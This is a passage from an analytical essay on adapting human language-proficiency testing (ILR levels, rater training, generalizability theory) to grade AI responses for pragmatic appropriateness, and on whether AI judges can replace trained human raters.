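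- In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of 200 Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong.

Roughly the same tasks therefore seem to be hard for models and people, with many exceptions. That is enough for comparing averages, but not for concluding that a model can do every simple task because it has done a difficult one.

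Levels can stay in order of difficulty for models when researchers define them by what a task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and social understanding, with levels from 0 to "5+". They used GPT-4o to apply the scales to 16,108 test questions and plotted how often each model succeeded at each level. For Llama 3.1 405B, success on questions that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science fell as the level rose, reaching 50 percent at 4.3, which Zhou and colleagues call the model's ability on that scale. The model can still fail questions below 4.3, but it fails less often at lower levels.

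Zhou and colleagues have much less evidence about appropriateness, because most of the benchmarks they used made no demand on social understanding at all.

### Little room at the top

The ILR scale also has a ceiling problem, because few people test at its top levels. The FBI gives 2,000 to 3,000 speaking tests a year. In 2021, Brooks and Call reported that 4 percent of its examinees were at levels 4 and 4+ and 1 percent, or 20 to 30 people a year, were at level 5. FSI no longer separates the levels from 4 upward, but the FBI keeps level 5, partly because its own speaking testers must hold it.

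Brooks and Call say that people often equate level 5 with perfect grammar, few fillers such as "um", and a rich stock of rare words and idioms. A current model can manage all of this in a widely used language without much trouble. Raters who relied on these signs would put most good models at or near the top, where the scale has been used least to tell examinees apart. A company choosing between two models would learn only that both write very well.

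Brooks and Call also tested whether those signs separate the best human speakers. They chose 15 recordings, five each at levels 4, 4+ and 5, and had 11 raters of English rank them from best to worst. The rankings produced four tiers, though the researchers couldn't reliably place four of the speakers. The tiers didn't differ significantly in grammatical errors, fillers or rare vocabulary. But each tier had only two to four speakers, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

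The tiers did differ in how speakers handled the question. Top-tier speakers stayed on topic in all their responses, compared with 75 to 79 percent for the other tiers. They summarized their main points in 54 percent of responses, compared with 10 percent in the lowest tier. They were also better at introducing a new idea and connecting it to the question. One speaker, asked about technology and war, moved from battlefield medicine to policies for veterans who survive with lifelong injuries.

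This suggests that graders should look at what a response accomplishes, which supports scoring it for strategic adequacy and discourse coherence. But some signs of these qualities may mean less in a model. A person who sums up an argument without preparation shows that they have kept track of it. Chatbots often end with a summary by default, even when the response is poor. On a language test, this would be a failure of measurement invariance, because the same behavior would reflect skill in only one of the groups.

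Raters could avoid the ceiling by following the scale's rules more strictly. Under the revised writing descriptions, strength in one aspect isn't enough for a higher level. If a model wrote excellent policy papers but failed simple level 2 social tasks, a strict rater might give it a 1+. Neither that rating nor a 4+ would show that the model was strong at one kind of task and weak at the other.

### Interviews and fixed prompts

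In a typical oral proficiency interview, the tester begins with easy conversation, finds a comfortable level for the speaker, and then sets harder tasks until the speaker can no longer manage them. Someone might describe a car accident well but fall back on short, halting sentences when asked who should be liable if nobody was driving. The speaker's rating is the highest level they can sustain, so the tester needs evidence of failure as well as success.

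Most AI tests use a fixed list of prompts, which the model answers without any follow-up. The hardest of Baluta's 12 prompts was at level 3+. If a model handled all 12 well, she would know that it could cope with tasks up to 3+ but not at what level it would begin to struggle. A single prompt also leaves out the half of strategic adequacy that involves recovering from a misunderstanding. If the model misreads "the deposit" in a request for a letter to a landlord, a fixed test ends with the wrong letter, while an interviewer can say "No, he's refusing to return it" and see how well the model recovers.

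*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* proposes replacing fixed tests with adaptive ones. The developer first estimates each question's characteristics, such as difficulty, and then chooses the questions that will reveal the most about each model. This would avoid wasting dozens of easy questions on a strong model.

Adaptive testing depends on test-takers who pass one level also being able to pass the levels below it. A model might handle level 4 arguments well but fail simple social requests at level 1. An interviewer who starts at the bottom would see it fail and stop. Another who starts at level 3 would see it succeed, move up and never return to the easy requests. Their ratings would differ by almost four levels even though they followed the same rule. A statistical adaptive test would produce a smaller gap because it weighs all the answers together, but it would also skip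 questions that look far too easy.

Breakdown is also harder to recognize in a model. In the FBI study, a speaker in the lowest tier who was arguing against body cameras for police lost control of a sentence, apologized and started it again, and anyone could hear the strain. A model that has misunderstood a situation usually keeps writing fluently, so the interviewer has to notice that the content is wrong, which may take knowledge of the culture or the subject.

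Models do have one advantage as interviewees. Sühr and colleagues point out that each test of a model can start fresh, without memory or practice effects. Unlike in a human interview, a tester could save the conversation at the point where the model went wrong and replay it from there, first with a gentle hint and then with a blunter one.

### Many runs of the same model

When a test is repeated, the same prompt can produce a good response on one run and a bad one on the next. The result also depends on the model's settings and standing instructions. In the Arabic study, adding one sentence raised Gemini's scores for cultural appropriateness. A proficiency level would therefore apply only to a particular version of a model with particular instructions, and someone would have to decide how many prompts and runs were enough to assign it.

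A generalizability study can answer that question. In an invented example, several models respond to the same set of prompts, and every response has one agreed score. The analysis finds three sources of variance:

- 0.10 between models, because some are better overall;
- 0.30 for model by prompt, because one model may be best at condolences and another at complaints;
- 0.20 between runs, because the same model does better on some attempts than on others.

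Only the first reflects what the tester wants to know. The reliability of a model's average score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + \dfrac{0.30}{n_p} + \dfrac{0.20}{n_p n_r}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of prompts and $n_r$ is the number of runs per prompt. With 12 prompts and three runs of each, the model-by-prompt part shrinks to 0.30/12 = 0.025 and the run part to 0.20/36 = 0.0056, so the reliability is 0.10/0.1306, or about .77. With one prompt run 36 times, the run part is still 0.0056, but the model-by-prompt part stays at 0.30 and the reliability drops to about .25.

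| Prompts | Runs of each | Responses per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | .25 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | .77 |
| 36 | 1 | 36 | .88 |

Repeating a prompt 36 times averages out the random variation between runs, but not the effect of choosing that prompt. If the prompt happens to suit model A, it will suit model A every time, so even a million runs would leave the reliability at .25.

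The tester could still report a very high figure by treating the prompt as fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the variation tied to the prompt then stops counting as error and becomes part of what analysts are measuring. In the invented example, this raises the figure from .25 to 0.40/0.4056, or about .99. Both figures are correct, but the .99 describes how well the test ranks models on this one prompt, while the .25 describes how well it ranks them on prompts of this kind. NIST makes the same distinction for benchmarks and warns that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider range those questions represent.

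Assigning levels is harder than ranking models. If all the prompts are unusually easy, every model scores higher and the ranking stays the same, but models that should be at level 3 may all be placed at level 4. If differences in difficulty between prompts add another 0.30 of variance, then with 12 prompts and three runs, the dependability of the score for assigning a level would be 0.10/0.1556, or about .64, instead of .77.

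Real data can give more favorable results. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 100 times on each of ten prompts and scored the originality of their ideas automatically. Differences between models accounted for 41 percent of the variance, prompts for 36 percent, model by prompt for 12 percent and repeated runs for 11 percent. With those shares, a ranking would have a reliability of about .77 with one prompt run 36 times and .97 with 12 prompts run three times each. But all ten prompts were ways of asking for uses of a plastic bottle. Models would probably change rank more often if the prompts covered situations as different as a funeral and a parking fine.

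*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan, based on a generalizability study, that used the calls first for new questions and then for new wordings. Setting randomness to zero doesn't solve the problem either because, as Messing notes, always showing the model's most probable next word hides its uncertainty.

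Averaging doesn't correct for a change of version. If the developer updates the model halfway through the test, the average of the 36 responses describes neither the old version nor the new one. Baluta reduced this risk by naming the version and collecting all the responses within a week, but her results may not hold for its successor. People's language skills change too, but gradually. A company that relied on a model's level would have to repeat at least part of the test after each update.

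### Scoring responses instead of abilities

Someone who wants to grade AI responses can reply that they never meant to measure a human-like ability. They might claim only that a particular version of a model, given particular instructions, responded suitably to 85 percent of requests about bereavement, complaints and appointments. This claim doesn't assume that models share a trait with people.

The National Academies' *A Principled Approach to Language Assessment* (2020) separates the score for a performance from conclusions about real-world ability, even for human examinees. Bachman and Palmer's assessment use argument does the same. Baluta's Response Adequacy Level also describes a text rather than its writer. Sühr and colleagues accept a similar distinction, since they call benchmarks useful for ranking models and object only to treating the results as measurements of traits.

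The reply largely answers the objection about measurement invariance. It also removes the need to find the level at which a model starts to fail, because a company that cares about bereavement, complaints and appointments can sample prompts from all three. The company would still need to test conversations of several turns if its users have them.

The reply answers the objection about the order of the levels if the company reports a separate success rate for each kind of request, because nobody then has to infer one rate from another. If the company reports "level 3" instead, readers will assume that the model also meets the lower levels, since the label means that for people. The National Academies found that the ILR framework can blur the line between a score, its interpretation and its use even at FSI, where everyone involved works with the scale. A procurement officer who reads "level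 3" in a sales brochure is unlikely to distinguish the three, so new labels would be safer.

Scoring the text instead of the writer doesn't remove the ceiling effect, because fluent responses still bunch together at the top of the scale. It doesn't solve the problem of prompts and runs either. The category "requests about bereavement" covers far more requests than anyone will test, so the company is still generalizing from a sample and needs enough different prompts to justify the generalization.

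### Testing the order of the levels

Researchers could test fairly directly whether the ILR levels keep their order of difficulty for models. They would write prompts at levels 1 to 4, with equal numbers of social and informational tasks at each level. A simple social task might be refusing a cup of coffee, and a demanding one might be telling a colleague that her late husband owed the firm money. Informational tasks could range from giving opening hours to defending a tax reform. The balance matters because if most of the easy prompts were social, the levels would seem out of order for a model that was merely bad at social tasks.

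People with known ILR ratings would answer some of the same prompts. Raters from the relevant community would judge whether each response did what the situation required, without knowing the prompt's intended level or whether a person or a model had written the response. If people's success didn't fall as the prompts' intended level rose, the researchers would have labeled the prompts badly and could conclude nothing about models.

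The researchers would then plot the success rate at each level, much as Zhou and colleagues did. Suppose people rated at level 3 succeeded on 95, 90, 75 and 35 percent of the prompts at levels 1 to 4. A model that succeeded on 98, 93, 85 and 70 percent would be stronger, but the levels would have the same order of difficulty. A model that succeeded on 72, 90, 88 and 85 percent would do worst at level 1, so a high rating would be misleading. A single failure on an easier prompt paired with a success on a harder one would be weak evidence of a different order. If a model passes 90 percent of level 2 prompts and 60 percent of level 4 prompts, it will fail the easier and pass the harder of a random pair about 6 percent of the time.

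The study would need a lot of prompts. With success rates around 80 percent and 20 prompts at each level, chance alone could produce a gap of about 25 percentage points between two levels. With 80 prompts, that falls to about 12. Eighty social and 80 informational prompts at each of four levels would make 640. Running each prompt once would be enough, since new prompts add more information than repeats.

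The order might hold for informational tasks but not for social ones. A single level would then be wrong, but two separate scales might work. If a model succeeded on nearly everything, the researchers would face another ceiling effect and would have to write harder prompts before they could draw any conclusions about the order.

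## Whether trained raters agree about pragmatic appropriateness

Human grading of AI responses works only if different raters apply the criteria in roughly the same way. Federal agencies rely on training to achieve this. Research on tests of human examinees suggests that training makes each rater more consistent but often leaves some raters harsher than others.

### What training changes

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, compared 16 raters, half of them experienced, before and after training. They scored the content, rhetorical control and language of overlapping sets of essays from a pool of 60 written for UCLA's English placement exam. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in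 severity remained.

*Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* lists her 1994 work among studies in which training failed to improve agreement between raters. It also quotes her view that training can't make raters "duplicates of each other" but can make them more self-consistent.

Suppose Ana would give a letter a 3 both today and next month, while Ben would give it a 2 both times. Both are self-consistent, but they aren't interchangeable, because the examinee's result depends on which of them reads the letter. If they score enough of the same letters, a many-facet Rasch model can correct for Ben's severity, but it can do little about a rater who gives the same letter a 3 in the morning and a 1 in the afternoon. Self-consistent raters are therefore enough for a company that collects overlapping ratings and adjusts them, but raters need to be interchangeable if the company sends each response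 to only one of them and reports the raw score.

Large testing programs don't fully achieve this either. *Examining Rater Performance on the CELBAN Speaking* (Wang, Coetzee and colleagues, 2020) analyzed Canada's English test for nurses who trained abroad. Two trained raters conduct each interview, taking turns questioning the nurse and scoring. Each independently gives a score from 6 to 9, then they confer, and a third rater steps in if they can't agree. Nurses need an 8 in speaking to register.

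The data covered 115 raters and 2,698 examinees. Before conferring, raters gave identical scores 69.2 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because 59 percent of all the scores were 8s. Two raters who assigned scores at random in the same proportions would match about 44 percent of the time, so the unweighted kappa is roughly .45.

The raters' severity ranged from −1.35 to 1.46 logits, though the raters at the two extremes had scored only 12 and 4 nurses. Two raters with about 400 scores each were still 1.69 logits apart. If an average rater had an even chance of giving a nurse an 8 instead of a 7 on some criterion, the more lenient of these two would give her the 8 about 69 percent of the time and the harsher one about 30 percent. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the raters' training, so their study can't show how much the training reduced these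 differences.

The results by criterion are more encouraging for pragmatics. Two of the test's eight criteria are initiative, which includes establishing rapport, and the use of communication strategies such as clarifying. Scores on both fitted the Rasch model about as well as grammar scores did. Five raters were unusually harsh on grammar, while only one deviated from the others on initiative. Raters apparently found the interpersonal criteria no harder to apply consistently, although a halo effect could also explain this if each rater's general impression influenced all eight scores.

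### Five trainees and an agreed standard

In *Development and Effectiveness of a Rater Training Curriculum*, Ortega, Iñiguez and colleagues (2023) trained nine people with backgrounds in medicine or languages to rate medical students' Spanish. The trainees watched recordings of students interviewing actors who played patients, and scored the students from 1 to 5 in six categories. They also studied narrated examples, practiced with a partner, discussed their scores with experts and did exercises on unconscious bias. The training took them 11 to 30 hours.

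One trainee didn't finish and three had no time to continue. The other five each scored 12 recordings alone, and the researchers compared their totals with scores that four experts had agreed on. To qualify, a trainee needed a dependability coefficient of at least .80. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between students rather than between the trainee and the experts. Anyone who fell short received a detailed report and an hour's video call with two trainers, then scored 12 new recordings, for up to three rounds. The table gives each coefficient, with the trainee's average distance from the experts' total in brackets. Totals are out of 30.

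| Trainee | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .93 (+0.9) | | |
| B | .84 (+1.8) | | |
| C | .46 (+3.6) | .72 (+2.7) | .85 (+1.6) |
| D | .66 (+3.8) | .76 (+0.8) | .81 (+1.8) |
| E | .33 (+5.3) | .71 (−1.3) | .65 (+4.1) |

Trainee C became steadily less generous, so individual feedback against an agreed standard may reduce differences in severity that group training leaves in place. It didn't work for Trainee E, who went from much too generous to slightly too harsh and back again. With five people and no scores from before the course, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback. If a program certifies A to D and turns E away, some of the agreement among its raters also comes from selection.

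The category closest to pragmatic appropriateness is "communication", which combines fulfilling the task, building rapport, adjusting register and handling cultural issues respectfully. Ortega and colleagues report agreement only for the total score across all six categories, so a trainee could qualify while judging register quite differently from the experts. Several trainees named communication and comprehension as the hardest categories to understand.

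### Requests, refusals and role plays

Researchers who test pragmatics in a second language have had to define appropriateness more narrowly. Hudson, Detmer and Brown (1992), in *A framework for testing cross-cultural pragmatics*, focused on requests, refusals and apologies. They varied the speaker's power relative to the listener, how well the two know each other, and how much the speaker is imposing. A request could range from borrowing a housemate's dictionary to asking a professor to give up a Saturday. Raters considered, among other things, whether the response performed the right speech act, how much the examinee said, which expressions they used and how direct they were. The follow-up, *Developing prototypic measures of cross-cultural pragmatics* (1995), turned the framework into six kinds of test.

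Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain (1999), in *Evaluating Six Measures of EFL Learners' Pragmatic Competence*, gave six tests to 25 students at a university in Tokyo. Three of the tests needed raters. Three people scored each of these for overall appropriateness on a five-point scale, with instructions to ignore grammar. Their agreement depended heavily on the test's format.

| Test | Correlation between pairs of raters | Reliability of the three raters' average | Raters needed for a reliability of .80 |
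|---|---|---|---|
| Role play on video | .79 to .84 | .93 | about 1 |
| Recorded spoken replies | .51 to .64 | .80 | about 3 |
| Written replies | .16 to .30 | .49 | about 12 |

The third and fourth columns rely on the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from the average correlation $r$ between two of them:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ at .24 and three raters, this gives 0.72/1.48, or about .49. All these figures are for a student's total score over 24 speech acts, and agreement on a single reply would be lower.

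Raters probably agreed least on the written replies because the replies were too similar. Students had a week to write them at home, and the scores had a standard deviation of 6.7 points out of a possible 120, compared with 10.5 for the role plays. One rater's highest total is also recorded as 139.9, which is above the maximum. This error could have distorted that rater's correlations with the other two, but the other two raters' scores correlated at only .27.

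AI responses are more like these written replies than like the role plays, because they are polished texts and most are at least acceptable. The role-play raters could also hear hesitation and see discomfort, which a grader of text cannot. The .93 is therefore a poor guide to how well people would agree on AI responses, and the .49 may be closer.

Raters whose scores correlate highly can still differ in severity. In the recorded-speech test, two raters gave average totals of 81.6 and 84.4, while the third, the only one who wasn't a language teacher, gave 65.2. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain wonder whether teachers are more tolerant of learners' efforts than other people. One rater is too few to tell, but the difference is a reason to check whether professional assessors are more forgiving than the people who will read the AI's responses.

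### Why the raters differ

A group of raters can agree without any training if they have enough in common. In *Rater Behaviour When Judging Language Learners' Pragmatic Appropriateness in Extended Discourse*, Sydorenko, Maynard and Guntly (2014) rated 64 performances on a six-point scale with no level descriptions. The 32 learners had asked a busy instructor for help with homework. The instructor appeared on video and replied between the learners' turns, so the learners had to negotiate. The three researchers' scores had a reliability of .95, though it fell to .81 on some other tasks in the wider project. All three were English teachers in their thirties who knew the research on speech acts, which may explain why they agreed without training.

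The raters disagreed for two main reasons. Sometimes they had different ideas of what a student may properly say. When one learner suggested discussing the homework over lunch, one rater marked the response appropriate and commented "Clever!", while the other two marked it inappropriate. At other times, clumsy English left the learner's intention unclear. When a student said "Maybe it it will cost cost you many times to help me", two raters heard an awkward attempt to be considerate, and the third heard someone openly admitting to being a burden.

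Current models rarely write clumsy sentences in widely used languages, so the second cause should matter less for AI responses. Raters would also have less reason to give the benefit of the doubt to a fluent model than to a learner, who may sound curt because they don't know any softer wording. The remaining disagreements would more often be about norms, which are harder to resolve by training raters.

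The raters also judged expressions in context. They marked "Thank you all the same" as inappropriate in one recording and appropriate in another, where the words around it made it sound less sullen. Of the 19 performances that scored above 5, 14 contained no softening expression such as "I was wondering if you could". A rubric that awarded points for polite phrases would not have measured what these raters valued.

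Raters can also reach the same score for different reasons. According to Sydorenko and colleagues, the applied linguist Naoko Taguchi trained her raters and obtained a reliability of .92 in a 2011 study, yet they still focused on different qualities, such as politeness, content, clarity or wordiness, and weighted them differently. *Variations in Rating Scale Functioning In Assessing Pragmatic Performance in L2 Chinese* (Li, Taguchi and Xiao, 2019) found that two native Chinese speakers interpreted its rating scale differently. The scale combined communicative function, appropriateness and grammar in a single score and was too general to capture the differences between speech acts.

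Raters can still differ in severity when they use detailed criteria. For *Validating task-based assessment of L2 pragmatics in interaction using mixed methods* (2013), Youn wrote criteria based on close analysis of how examinees talked in role plays. Twelve raters then scored 102 examinees, and they were internally consistent but differed in severity. Youn's *Rater variability across examinees and rating criteria in paired speaking assessment* (2018), which appears to cover the same raters and examinees, reports more bias linked to particular criteria than to particular examinees. A single severity correction for each rater would not remove bias linked to particular criteria.

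J. D. Brown's review, *Questions and answers about language testing statistics* (2015), describes a role-play test in which Grabowski divided pragmatics further, examining sociolinguistic, sociocultural and psychological knowledge alongside grammar. The review gives no agreement figures for these parts.

The most successful training in this literature prepared raters for the least demanding task. In a 2008 study by Carsten Roever, which Sydorenko and colleagues also describe, three raters gave similar scores after one hour of training. They only had to decide whether a reply fitted the situation, not how appropriate it was overall. Giving graders of AI responses a similarly simple decision could improve agreement, but they would learn less about each response.

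### Agreement on AI responses

There is much less evidence about open-ended AI responses. The best comes from the Arabic study of cultural appropriateness, where raters who had calibrated on sample ratings reached an intraclass correlation of 0.58.

If the 0.58 describes a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the average of the three raters. But even a reliable average can differ from every rater's opinion. Where those raters split between 1 and 5, an average of 3 would suggest a mediocre response, when some readers would welcome it and others would find it offensive.

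Other studies of AI output give only indirect evidence. Raters agreed poorly on the coherence of OpenAI's summaries, but those ratings also covered grammar. The *JuICE* dataset leaves out errors that its raters disagreed about. In the study of Persian politeness, even native speakers disagreed with the researchers' answer key on *taarof* about one time in five.

Multiple-choice tests of pragmatics can't fill the gap, because they measure whether an examinee recognizes a suitable reply rather than whether the examinee can write one. The students in Tokyo averaged 70 points out of 120 on the multiple-choice test and 92 on the written one. The tests were scored differently, so the higher written score doesn't show that writing was easier, but neither score could replace the other. A model that picks the most tactful of three apologies may still write a tactless one, just as some models identified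 a user's country and then answered in the wrong units.

No one seems to have measured how well raters agree on the appropriateness of AI responses before and after training, so the case for training them still rests on studies in which raters graded people.

### One reply and two communities

An invented example shows what training could and couldn't fix. A hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients in English. A patient signing as Folake Adeyemi writes that she is 71 and that the hearing clinic has canceled her appointment twice. The chatbot replies, "Hi Folake! Ugh, twice is so annoying. I can get you in on Thursday at 10. Shall I book it?"

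Raters score the reply for sociocultural fit on three levels:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 3 | The intended reader would find the form of address, tone and cultural references natural from this sender in this situation. |
| 2 | The reader would notice something too familiar, too distant or foreign, but wouldn't mind much. |
| 1 | The reader would probably feel insulted, or feel that the sender had written for somebody else. |

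The descriptions refer to the effect on a reader because a list of approved phrases would ignore context. Li and colleagues' Chinese scale had redundant categories, which they attributed to descriptions that listed features of a performance without helping raters interpret them.

A rater in Auckland gives the reply a 3 because first names are normal there between strangers of any age, and "Ugh" sounds sympathetic. A rater in Lagos gives it a 1 because in her community a stranger doesn't call a woman of 71 by her bare first name, and the breezy tone makes light of the patient's trouble. Both have read the descriptions correctly, and many of their neighbors would agree with them.

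Other disagreements about the same reply would be errors. One rater might give it a 1 because Thursday is too long to wait, which is a question of strategic adequacy. Another might give it a 3 because he didn't notice the patient's age. A third might give it a 3 one day and a 1 another day. Training should reduce all of these errors, and it seems sensible to have raters practice on sample responses with written explanations.

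More training wouldn't settle whether the Auckland or the Lagos rating should count, so the company has to say who the intended reader is. If the hospital is in Lagos, the Lagos rating should count. If the hospital is in Auckland and the patient moved there from Nigeria, the company would do better to report both scores than to record a 2 that neither rater gave. The raters may still agree on how to improve the reply. "Good morning, Mrs. Adeyemi" might seem slightly stiff in Auckland and earn a 2 there, but a reply that scores 2 in Auckland and 3 in Lagos is safer than one that scores 3 and 1.

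Training can also hide this kind of disagreement. If an instructor teaches every rater that first names are friendly, raters in Lagos will give more 3s and the agreement statistics will improve, but patients in Lagos will be no happier with first names. Sydorenko and colleagues raise a similar doubt about human examinees, whose real listeners have had no rater training. Higher agreement after training is good evidence of less error only if the scores also match the reactions of ordinary readers.

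### Which norms apply to a machine?

Raters may imagine different senders when they read "from this sender" in the level descriptions, and this alone could make two raters from the same community disagree. The Lagos rater would find the first name rude if she pictured a young receptionist. If she pictured a machine, which has no age or rank, she might not care, or she might find the forced friendliness even worse.

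Language testers face a related problem because some native speakers hold foreign learners to special norms, overlooking behavior they would resent in other native speakers. Readers might also hold machines to special norms, which nobody can derive from the norms for people.

Apologies are a good test of whether raters agree. *Criteria and Bias in Native English Teachers' Assessment of L2 Pragmatic Appropriacy* found that teachers judged apologies mainly on five things: the expression of apology, an explanation, an offer to repair the damage, a promise for the future and politeness. A chatbot that keeps no record of the conversation can't honestly promise to do better next time. A rater who applied the human criteria would still mark its apology down for lacking a promise, even though another rater, considering what the chatbot can do, would penalize it for making one.

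When a model drafts something for a user to send, such as a letter to her landlord, she is the speaker, so the human norms clearly apply. When a chatbot speaks for itself or for a hospital, the company could reasonably let readers decide about forms of address and tone, since they may feel slighted or patronized. Promises and claims to have feelings are different, because a reply can please its reader and still be untrue. Raters should record such untruths separately, as they would a factual error.

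### A study that could settle it

Researchers could write 16 prompts for each of the eight combinations of power, familiarity and imposition, and collect one response per prompt, using a mix of models. They would divide the 128 responses into two matched sets. Twenty raters from each of two communities would score the first set using the same level descriptions. Half the raters in each community, chosen at random, would then receive training with individual feedback, while the rest spent the same time scoring without feedback. All the raters would then score the second set and rescore 20 responses from the first.

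The researchers would label a random half of the responses on screen as written by a human employee and the rest as written by a chatbot. A consistent difference in ratings between the two would show that raters apply separate norms to machines. The researchers would also ask untrained readers from both communities whether they would be comfortable receiving each response in the second set.

If training reduces error, the trained raters should agree more than the untrained ones within each community, score the repeated responses more consistently, and predict the readers' reactions better. If trained raters from the two communities still score differently, and their readers differ in the same way, the company should keep separate scores. If training makes the two groups' scores converge while their readers still differ, it has taught the raters to ignore a real difference.

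Where enough certified ILR assessors exist, including them as a third group in each community would show whether professional training adds anything to a native speaker's judgment. The study would also show how many raters a company needs. If two trained raters from the same community correlate at .50 on individual responses, averaging four raters' scores would give a reliability of .80. Reaching the same reliability would take 12 raters per response if the correlation stays near .25.

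## Whether AI judges can take the place of trained raters

Few companies will pay twelve trained people to read every response. An AI judge, a language model prompted to score responses using written criteria, can read thousands overnight without getting tired. Unlike a person, it can also score a response again with no memory of the first time. The 110,571 calls to AI judges in Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, cost about $460. AI judges would save a lot of money if their scores were as good as those of trained raters.

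### Exams with official answers

Lin (2026) makes a strong case in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that AI judges can replace trained raters. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, including mathematics and geography questions, translations and essays. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, along with a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers.

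Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2 percent. More reasoning effort when answering raised Luna's marks by up to 14 percent of full marks, but more effort when grading changed the marks judges gave by less than 1 percent. Six configurations of stronger, more expensive models gave nearly the same scores. The judges didn't favor long answers. Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but got almost the same average mark.

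Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. The intraclass correlation, which here is the share of score variation that reflects real differences between answers, was .880 with the full rubric and .888 when judges had the official answer but no criteria or level descriptions. Removing the official answer as well lowered the correlation to .628 and raised scores by about 7 percent of full marks. Judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but they did much worse on questions where they needed the official answer to check a response.

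Similarly, raters on the FBI's translation exam who can't read the source language rely on two answer keys. A good key contains much of the expertise the grader would otherwise need.

No human examiner marked Lin's answers, so the study shows that the judges agreed with each other and recognized the official answers, but it doesn't show that they would agree with people. The judges also scored the six writers' essays within a range of 4 percent of full marks, even with criteria that defined up to 26 levels. Lin notes that the essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

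### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's audit compared AI judges with people on 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public dataset. Twelve models from four providers scored the Portuguese essays three times each, and eleven of them scored the English ones. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting the data. The AI judges had a written rubric but no model answers.

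Choosing an AI judge by its correlation with human scores can miss large differences in how harshly judges grade. On the Portuguese essays, the correlations for all twelve judges were between .47 and .56. But on the exam's 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 scored the essays an average of 30 points higher than people did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Baluta tested, scored them 189 points lower.

Correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Suppose people gave three essays 500, 600 and 700. A judge that gave them 530, 630 and 730 and a judge that gave them 311, 411 and 511 would both correlate perfectly with the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, the first judge would pass two of the essays and the second would pass none.

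The correlations are weaker evidence against AI judges than they seem. The Portuguese essays had only one set of human scores, which came from online correction services and are of unknown reliability. Two trained raters independently scored each English essay, and their scores correlated at .62 to .77, depending on the essay set. The best AI judges' scores correlated with one of these raters' at .51 to .69. But the trained raters were much closer to each other in severity than the AI judges were. The two raters' averages differed by 1 percent of the score range or less, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. A range across eleven judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but Sunkavalli allowed for this by comparing standard deviations, and the AI judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

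*Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), a smaller study, found less of a gap between people and models. It compared ten older models with two certified raters. Thirty American college students learning Chinese each wrote two stories and two email replies, according to the paper's earlier version, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025). In the Rasch analysis of overall scores, the two human raters differed in severity by 0.61 logits. Nine of the models were within 0.87 logits of each other, and the tenth, Gemini 2.0, was much harsher.

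One of the human raters had first shown the models scored examples, much as an agency calibrates its raters, while Sunkavalli's judges had only a rubric. So examples may make AI judges more similar in severity, but neither study tested the same judges with and without examples.

On overall scores, the best model for each task agreed with one of the raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. Chance may explain some of this, because each task compared ten models with two raters on only 30 pieces of writing. On one email task, GPT-4o had a weighted kappa of .741 with the first rater but .475 with the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best judge on one story task and among the worst on the other. Jiao and colleagues warn against using the sample to rank models.

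### When the judge changes

A company can adjust to a harsh AI judge if it stays equally harsh. But when Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider on the Portuguese essays, the average score shifted in every pair.

| Old model | New model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
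| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 would see scores drop by 133 points even if the students wrote just as well. The shifts between model versions had no common direction, so nobody could have predicted the next one from the last. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, and its software may have contributed to some of the changes.

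Human raters' scoring also drifts, so agencies recalibrate their raters, but they don't replace a whole panel at once. During the audit, the platform also withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account, so the model never scored the English essays.

### Repeated scoring and calibration

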